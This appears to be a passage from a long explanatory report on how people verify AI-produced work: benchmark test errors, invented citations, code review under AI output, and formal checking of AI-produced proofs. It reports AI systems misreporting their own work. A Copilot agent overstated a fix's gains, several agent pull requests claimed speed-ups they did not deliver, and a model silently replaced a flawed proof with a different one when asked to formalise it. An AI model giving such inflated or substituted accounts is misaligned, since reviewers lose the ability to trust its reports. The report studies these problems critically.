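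Brand and Denain had reason to be confident, because maintainers had merged the human solution to every problem and three annotators had approved every problem. But a maintainer who merges a patch only has to decide whether that patch is good, and has no reason to ask whether its tests would also accept a different correct patch.

OpenAI's audit covered problems that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Lenient tests make a problem easier to pass, so problems with such tests are more likely to be among the other 362. The maintainers in METR's study found some faulty patches that had passed the tests. The tests therefore reject some correct patches and accept some faulty ones, and we can't tell from a model's score which error is more common.

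In the same report, OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

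The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so can let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents and researcher did so in 4.1% (about 30 tasks). The cheaper review, by the agents and researcher, therefore seems to have been weakest at finding the flaw that leads people to accept bad work.

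OpenAI has a stake in these findings, since tests that reject correct answers lower its own models' scores. But the examples it published are specific enough for outsiders to verify, and the most common faults are visible in the tests.

### Errors in a mathematics answer key

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each to solve, and the hardest take days. Marking a model's answer takes almost no effort, because a program compares it with a reference answer. Wei observed that preparing an answer key in advance makes every later check quick. But a wrong entry in the key can make every later check of that problem wrong.

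Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark. According to an article on systems-analysis.ru, another mathematician reviewed each problem, and a later review of a sample of 35 found two wrong reference answers and six problems with missing assumptions. In May 2026, the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and said people would review them thoroughly before it released new scores.

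The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar. This suggests that models had often lost marks for correct answers because of errors in the old key. The original benchmark was still useful for comparing models, but it understated how many problems they could solve.

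If a person needed five hours to re-examine each problem in such a benchmark thoroughly, all 350 would take 1,750 hours. An AI-assisted review can go over every problem first and direct specialists to the likely errors. OpenAI says of SWE-bench Pro that models can now help find flaws that previously took too much work to look for. Some of the rise in known errors may therefore be due to easier auditing rather than worse benchmarks.

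### References that reviewers did not look up

Finding an invented reference takes much less expertise than finding an error in a proof, because the checker only has to search for the cited work. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for untraceable references in 56,381 papers published by eight AI and security venues between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used software to compare 2.2 million references with bibliographic databases and the web, and it flagged 2,530. They checked each flagged reference by hand and found 739 invalid ones in 604 papers, or 1.07% of all the papers. Among papers from 2025, the share was 1.61%.

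AI systems may not have invented all of these. The average for 2020 to 2024 was already 0.89% of papers, and authors were copying faulty references from one another long before they had language models. The increase in 2025 is easier to attribute to AI than the total is.

Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 flagged references. If they worked on nothing else, they spent about 2,500 hours, or about an hour per reference. Checking a flagged reference takes longer than the usual minute or two because the checker has to rule out misspelled titles and other mistakes before concluding that the paper does not exist.

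Xu and colleagues surveyed 30 reviewers, and 77% said they do not check references thoroughly. The rule p × d × L > c helps explain why. Only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid, so at one minute per lookup, a reviewer would need roughly 50 hours to find each invalid one. Few reviewers would think that worthwhile, especially when most of the benefit would go to others. By contrast, lookups were worthwhile in the invented report with 120 claims because 2% of its references were fake.

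Software makes the search worthwhile by raising p. About 29% of the flagged references were invalid, so even at an hour per check, the team found an invalid one every three and a half hours. But a flag is not enough to accuse an author. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran similar software on 17,842 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. It flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed that 295 of them, or 10%, contained at least one invented reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were demonstrably invented.

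In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references that the company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. Some of the references were obviously fake without a search. One named its author as "Firstname Lastname", which suggests that nobody had read that entry carefully. Others would have passed a quick lookup. One linked to a real paper with a different title and different authors, so a reviewer who clicked on the link without comparing the details would have been reassured. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that GPTZero was using the analysis to promote its own citation checker.

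*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers, and found that they verify citations selectively, depending on the type of citation. That may be sensible when time is limited, since a reference that supports the main argument matters more than one in a list of background reading, but an invented reference in the background list is then likely to be missed. These audits tested only whether the cited works exist, so they did not count real references that fail to support the claims, which could be much more numerous.

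### Reviewer time, selection and disagreement

To apply these results to other work, an evaluator needs to know how much labour the second examination took as well as what it found. Only Xu and colleagues published a figure for this. For the other studies, the number of separate human judgements gives a rough idea of the scale.

| Audit | Human judgements | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, patches | About 340 | Recorded for each review but not published |
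| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | At least 828, plus second looks at reported flaws | Not published |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | At least 1,430 by engineers, plus a researcher's decisions | Not published |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Not published | Not published |
| Xu and colleagues, references | At least 2,530 | 16 people for about a month |

If each engineer spent half an hour on each SWE-bench Verified problem they reviewed, the first round of reviews took 414 hours, or about five hours for each flawed problem found. At two hours per review, it took about 20 hours for each flawed problem. Without knowing how long the reviews actually took, nobody can say whether auditing the other 362 problems would be worth the money.

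All but one of these audits concentrated on suspicious material, so the rate of flaws among the audited items is probably too high for the whole set. OpenAI's 59.4%, for example, applies to problems that o3 struggled with and should not be extended to all 500. The number of flaws found is a minimum for the whole set, because nobody looked closely at the rest. The filter for SWE-bench Pro left 445 tasks unflagged, and the reference checkers passed over more than two million citations.

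METR's study is the exception, since maintainers reviewed nearly all the passing patches for 95 problems, whether or not a patch looked suspicious. But METR recruited the maintainers by email, and they represent only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Test scores on the 95 problems were close to those on all 500, which makes it less likely that these problems were unusually easy or hard, but the scores don't show how strict the other nine projects' maintainers would be.

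The second examiners also disagreed with other competent people. METR's maintainers rejected 15 human patches that their own projects had merged, and one of OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro counted 49 more broken tasks than the other. More work would settle some disagreements, such as whether a reference exists or a mathematical answer is correct. Others are about how good work must be to be accepted, and more checking may not settle those. Two maintainers could agree on everything a patch does and still disagree about whether to merge it.

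## What software teams check when AI writes most of the code

METR paid its maintainers to review patches, but most reviewers have to fit reviews around their own programming. If AI helps their colleagues write more code, reviewers have more to check in the same working day. Company records, public code repositories and surveys give some idea of which checks they still do.

### Reviews at one company, 2024 to 2026

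In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing when each developer used the company's two main AI coding tools. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

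To estimate how much AI increased output, He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. The subtraction would remove any increase caused by everyone splitting their work into more pull requests to meet the target. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

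This method was not suitable for the review figures, which describe the whole company over time. Without a second company for comparison, we cannot tell how much of each change came from AI, the target or new review policies.

Monthly volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table below converts the published shares into approximate counts, setting monthly volume at 100 for the earlier period and 310 for the later one.

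| Pull requests with | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but most of that increase came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. The records don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes they approved without commenting. A typical approval also covered more code, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

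Waiting times peaked in 2025, when one in ten merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. The overall delay shrank in early 2026, but pull requests that received a written human comment remained slow. One in ten of those still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before AI output grew. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, and that human review itself did not get faster.

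Other teams may face a similar bottleneck. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on coding agents, cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. In that study, autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the difference to review, testing and the other stages between writing code and releasing it, though weak demand for more releases could also contribute.

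### Whether the missing reviews mattered

The company may have lost little by giving up these reviews. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Even before the target, about half of all pull requests received a silent approval, and some of those approvals may have been formalities. If the reviews it gave up were mainly of routine changes, where faults are rare or easy to fix, the company was following the rule p × d × L > c.

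He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes after a merge. In the following week, developers with an AI-labelled pull request were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than developers with an unlabelled one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general, not just with bug fixes.

None of these measures is sensitive enough to answer the question. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because lenient reviewers merge bad changes too. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The published revert figures also don't separate changes that a human reviewed from the rest.

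An invented example shows how much a revert rate can miss. Suppose that 10% of pull requests contain a serious fault, that a reviewer who writes comments would catch half of these faults, and that one in ten missed faults leads to a revert. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell by 18 percentage points, so an additional 0.9% of pull requests would carry a fault that a reviewer would have caught. At the company's average of about 7,000 pull requests a month, that is 63 more faults but only about six more reverts, which would be hard to notice. If only one pull request in 1,000 had a serious fault, the drop in comments would let through fewer than one extra fault a month, yet the revert rate could look flat in both cases.

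Automated reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for, but they would probably have missed many others, as the AI reviewers tested by Shen and colleagues did.

The number of bug fixes gives some reason for concern. At the level of AI use in April 2026, AI had raised bug-fix pull requests per developer to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Because He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their short-term measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

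Bhati cites Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which associated AI adoption with faster but less stable software delivery. The survey was observational, so AI may not have caused the instability.

Unread code could also make later checks slower. A reviewer who knows part of the program can judge a change to it faster, and people gain some of that knowledge by reviewing each other's work. If nobody but the author has looked at a third of recent changes, the next reviewer may have to learn that code from scratch. This slowdown would appear gradually and would not affect the revert rate within a few weeks.

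### Performance fixes merged without a measurement

Ordinary tests usually check only that a program still gives the right results, so they can't confirm a coding agent's claim that a change makes the program faster. Somebody has to time the old and new versions on the same task, several times because run times vary. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people accepted such claims without a measurement.

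Researchers started from 71,677 pull requests that six coding agents had opened in public repositories with more than 100 stars. They used a text filter, then language models, and finally their own judgement to identify 1,262 that tried to fix a performance problem. By October 2025, 625 of these had been merged, 480 had been closed without a merge, and the rest were still open.

Only 15% of the merged fixes included a measurement, such as a timing or a benchmark result. The other 530 or so had no published evidence of the gain, although somebody may have timed a few of them privately. Measurements were slightly more common among rejected fixes, at 20%. Reviewers asked for one in only 13 of the 480 rejected cases. In one of those, a reviewer asked GitHub's Copilot agent what its change would save in practice, and the agent replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described.

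Many merges happened too quickly for anyone to have carefully measured the code's speed. Half of all merges came within about 1.2 hours of the pull request opening. Often the person who had instructed the agent also merged its work. Of the 306 merges where this happened, 209 took place within an hour, and 97% of those 209 pull requests contain no text written by a human. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a JavaScript audio library, merged a 19-line fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. But the new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it still recomputes the data each time it draws the decoded audio.

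Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes themselves. They timed the code before and after each fix at three workload sizes, 12 times per version. At the largest size, 18 fixes delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine produced no significant gain or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a performance fix should normally leave behaviour unchanged.

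The results for these 30 fixes don't give a failure rate for all 625. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that included test changes and that they could build and time without a network, database or graphics hardware. Such fixes could be better or worse than the others.

Even a published measurement can be wrong. In a simpler trial of 23 rejected fixes whose pull requests included measurements, only six claims held up fully and four held up in part. One change to an add-on for the 3D program Blender was reported as a speed-up but made a benchmark 57 times slower. The "before" and "after" timings in its pull request came from the same version of the code. The trial used three runs per version and mostly artificial workloads, so some of the other claims might hold in normal use.

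A performance test can be too loose to show whether a change made the code faster. A fix to rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, was described as making one function two to seven times faster, but it was slower at every size tested. The test added with the fix allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds, so it would pass with or without the fix.

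Whether maintainers should time every fix depends on how much harm a bad one can do. If a useless fix would add only a few lines of clutter, merging it without timing it may be reasonable. A fix that slows the program or changes its results does more harm. Timing fixes may also be becoming less work for maintainers, since an AI agent built the code and ran the timings in the trial of rejected fixes.

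A repository's past merge rate for agent-written pull requests predicted whether a performance fix would be merged better than anything Qi and colleagues measured about the fixes themselves. Maintainers merged 33% of the performance fixes in repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent-written pull requests, and 84% in repositories that had merged over 90%. Maintainers may be using their past experience with an agent as a quick check, or some projects may have a policy for or against AI-written code.

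Human-written fixes often lack evidence too. Qi and colleagues cite a comparison by Peng and others in which 63.6% of humans' performance pull requests mentioned some validation, compared with 45.7% of agents'.

### What makes an AI review more expensive

A company that uses AI models to review code usually pays by the token, so the cost of a check depends on how much the model reads and writes. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poorly structured code raises that cost. It measured structure with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains problems such as complex functions, deeply nested conditions or duplicated logic.

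Researchers had four AI agents review each of 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 public repositories, then had a fifth make the changes the reviewers asked for. They ran the whole process with three language models. For changes of the same size, each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The typical pull request scored 2.8 in the lowest-scoring group and 9.7 in the highest. From the lower score to the higher, token use fell by about 22% to 35%.

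The agents took more steps to review the low-scoring code but did not write more comments about it. The size of the files seems to explain much of this pattern, because the association disappeared once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues accounted for file size. They suggest that unhealthy code tends to be in large files, which take more tokens to read. If so, splitting up a large file should reduce the tokens needed for later reviews, but tidying the code without shrinking the file might not.

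The researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before they had results, although the review agents had already started running. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth measure. The finding concerns only the cost of a check, not its chance of exposing a flaw. At the prices Shen and colleagues paid, a 35% saving would be about four cents per review for even the most expensive reviews. A pipeline of five agents costs more, but the condition of the code is unlikely to decide whether a company can afford AI review.

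### What reviewers say they do

According to He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey said they used AI daily. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review AI-written code. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. All respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

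| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites part of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
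| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The question about blocking asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably correct but they don't have time to verify it. The most common answer for human-written code was to ask for specific evidence, while for AI-written code it was to block approval until someone had resolved the uncertainty.

Respondents said they used tests to investigate AI-written code more often than human-written code, but were less willing to rely on passing tests to approve it. More of them wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves, which takes longer than reading a test report. They reported using about the same number of methods for both, with an average of 2.9 for AI-written code and 3.0 for human-written code.

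When asked directly, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, and 11.3% said they require less. In a separate question about difficult logic, 50.9% said they scrutinize AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. The questionnaire offered that answer only for AI-written changes, so its wording may have encouraged people to choose it. The questions about human-written code also always came first, which may have led respondents to exaggerate the contrast.

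### Comparing the answers with the records

The survey suggests that review is strict, while the company records and performance fixes contain many changes that nobody discussed. This difference doesn't show that reviewers misreport what they do, because the three studies cover different people. Rahman and colleagues recruited through public repositories and LinkedIn, He and colleagues studied a single company, and Qi and colleagues studied one type of fix.

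Both patterns could occur in the same team. The survey covered how people review a change once they have decided to review it, whereas the company's largest shift was in how many changes got a human review. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that the labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers at the company may therefore have been somewhat stricter with AI-written changes while the team reviewed a smaller share of its code.

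An experiment gives more reason to doubt the self-reports. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which Singh and others asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, which was randomly labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may think they are stricter with AI-written code than they are, or they may be stricter because of things the label doesn't convey, such as a large change from somebody who cannot explain it.

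Pull request records also understate how much AI-written code people examine. A reviewer who runs the code on a laptop before approving it leaves the same record as one who approves it unread. Developers may also have checked the code before opening the pull request. Bhati cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in what users committed. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of its turns. Pull request records contain none of this earlier work.

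## Cases from AI-produced mathematics

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its claim, so a reader who knows the subject can check it without running an experiment or asking for records. By contrast, a team checking a report with 120 claims may have to open as many as 120 sources. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case of work that can be checked in principle, but a proof can still be too long for anyone to check in practice.

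In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74% of space. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who reported after about four years of work that they were 99% certain of the result but could not certify all the computer calculations. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Hales still wanted to convince the world that his proof was correct. He and about 20 collaborators rewrote it in languages that a computer can check, and finished in 2014.

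By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing research-level proofs within hours or weeks, and often wrote the machine-checkable versions too.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software works correctly. A user first writes the theorem as code, then writes instructions from which Lean builds a complete proof. The complete proof records every use of a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules and that the whole proves the stated theorem. An AI system can propose steps by guesswork, because the kernel rejects any that don't follow.

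To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author could write the numbers as 2a and 2b and give a + b as the number whose double is the sum. The kernel would then check that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), using rules of arithmetic already proved in the library.

The kernel cannot check that the author's definition of "even" is the usual one. A faulty definition can make a theorem trivial. If nothing satisfies the formal definition of some complicated object, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all such objects, just as "every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes.

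An author can also leave a gap in a Lean proof with the keyword `sorry`, or assume a statement by declaring it an axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a checker can find both without reading the proof.

In the rule p × d × L > c, a formal proof reduces c, the cost of checking the logic, to the cost of running a program, and raises d, the chance of catching a logical error, almost to 1. But the program cannot detect a mistake in the theorem's statement, so people have to read the statement to find it.

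### 722 manuscripts in one release

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. To check the rest, somebody had to read the argument or write a formal version.

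OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites the news site Retraction Watch, says the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation.

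Together, the withdrawn and revised papers make up 2.4% of the release, including some with only minor corrections. That is a minimum, since nobody could have refereed 722 papers in a day.

Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI credits its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Either way, the sign error came to light so quickly that a little more checking before publication might have caught it.

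OpenAI says each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leike gave a figure of 12 hours for reviewing a machine-learning paper, which is not a full check. Suppose a referee needs 40 hours to check one family of results thoroughly. If each family counts as one result, the model used the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro for all 372, while referees would need nearly 15,000 hours, or about eight working years for one person. Checking only the 58% without formal proofs would still take about 8,600 hours.

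The three-hour average covers only the results OpenAI published. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the computing time per family was about 32 hours, not far below the referee's 40. But a company can run thousands of attempts at once, while only a few people may be able to referee a particular paper.

Even finding the papers worth checking took specialists' time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts related to his specialty in number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant and only one was formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said just going through the abstracts, listed in a document of about 40 pages, was overwhelming.

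Mathematicians often judge an unsolicited proof first by how it is written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a reply calling at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination".

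Readers cannot determine whether a proof is correct from the quality of its writing or from a chatbot's opinion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, an editor who discards every badly written manuscript will lose a lot of correct mathematics.

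Errors can also spread between papers. One mistake affected several manuscripts, which did not surprise Alex Townsend of Cornell University. He thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. The 722 papers fall into 372 families, so many share arguments. A referee can therefore expose more errors per hour by starting with the lemmas that several papers depend on than by picking papers at random.

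Referees could also better estimate p, the chance that a given manuscript is wrong, if they knew how the model fails. When it cannot solve a problem, it may report failure or produce a convincing false proof. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI released the total number of attempts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem.

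### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed, is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. This conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

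On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading the library at one second per line, the speed assumed earlier for the Bun code, would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two working years. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

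A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, declared full confidence in the proof. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprints their joint statement. It applies four criteria from a post on the Xena Project blog, dated eight days before Alpöge's release:

1. The statement is correct. The library proves Mathlib's existing version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
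2. The library compiles. Dozens of people ran it through Lean without errors and obtained the same export file, which contains the raw proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, some of them by other developers and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

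The formal statement already existed when Alpöge began. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before his proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit his argument. If a producer supplies both the statement and the proof, evaluators have to examine the statement more carefully.

The comparison under the third criterion guards against a misleading name. An author could define something easier to prove and call it "RiemannHypothesis" somewhere in the 17 million lines. The code would still compile, and a person looking only at the final theorem might not notice. The separate file keeps the statement independent of anything the library might have redefined.

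Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code could also, in principle, interfere with the check. The export file protects against this because it contains only data, which separate checkers can read without running any of the original code.

Sutherland published a log of his own checks, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises. Con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took 27 minutes 42 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps. Sutherland raised the limit and reran them, after which all 175,187 files had passed.

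Lean has had bugs, so several checkers are safer than one, provided they don't share mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2024) acknowledges that a checker written in Lean is not truly independent of Lean, but notes that its developers can use Lean to prove it correct. The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those guarantees assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

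The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the full export had still not finished by 22 November, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

People still had to judge whether Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a few lines long, but it relies on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers. Number theorists had already used these definitions to prove other theorems, and a serious mistake would probably have led to results that conflicted with known mathematics. As another test of the definitions, Sutherland examined whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

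People also had to decide which assumptions were acceptable. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. They include a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that covers only Dirichlet L-functions. A reader who saw only the name might think the proof covered much wider classes of functions.

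On 22 November, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The rules also have to work for proofs with no formal version, so they include a wait that may seem unnecessary for a proof that a computer can check in minutes.

### A formal proof that differs from the paper

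A formal proof may follow a different argument from the paper it accompanies. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to another of the seven problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI, they can, because a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop, in finite time, a singularity, which is a point where the equations stop working.

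According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, AI agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean code with a 166-page paper. Twelve days later, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reported finding no announcement that any outsider had compiled the code, audited its assumptions and confirmed that it stated the Clay problem correctly.

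In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code. They first illustrate the difficulty using the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the supposed factorisation equals −1. They asked the model to translate this argument into Lean, but it returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted that proof, even though the argument the user wanted to check is wrong.

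They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the solution of a simpler differential equation. Under the lemma, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough to bound the first m derivatives of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the first m + 5. This makes the Lean version weaker, so it cannot confirm the lemma as written. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the same pressure term by different formulas, with substantially different arguments.

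Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The formal proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound, so the extra derivative evidently did it no harm. But the extra derivative matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because the lemma as written has no formal proof.

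In the October release, 42% of main results had formal proofs. A reader may be able to trust those theorems, but still has to check the accompanying manuscript before relying on its intermediate steps.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This claim is about a procedure that must work for every possible text, so it does not rule out comparing one lemma with one piece of code. When they asked GPT-6 Astra whether Lemma 8.6 matched the code, it identified the discrepancy in 3 minutes 24 seconds. But they had told it where to look, and comparing all 166 pages would be a much larger job.

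### The Yang–Mills proof and the question it answers

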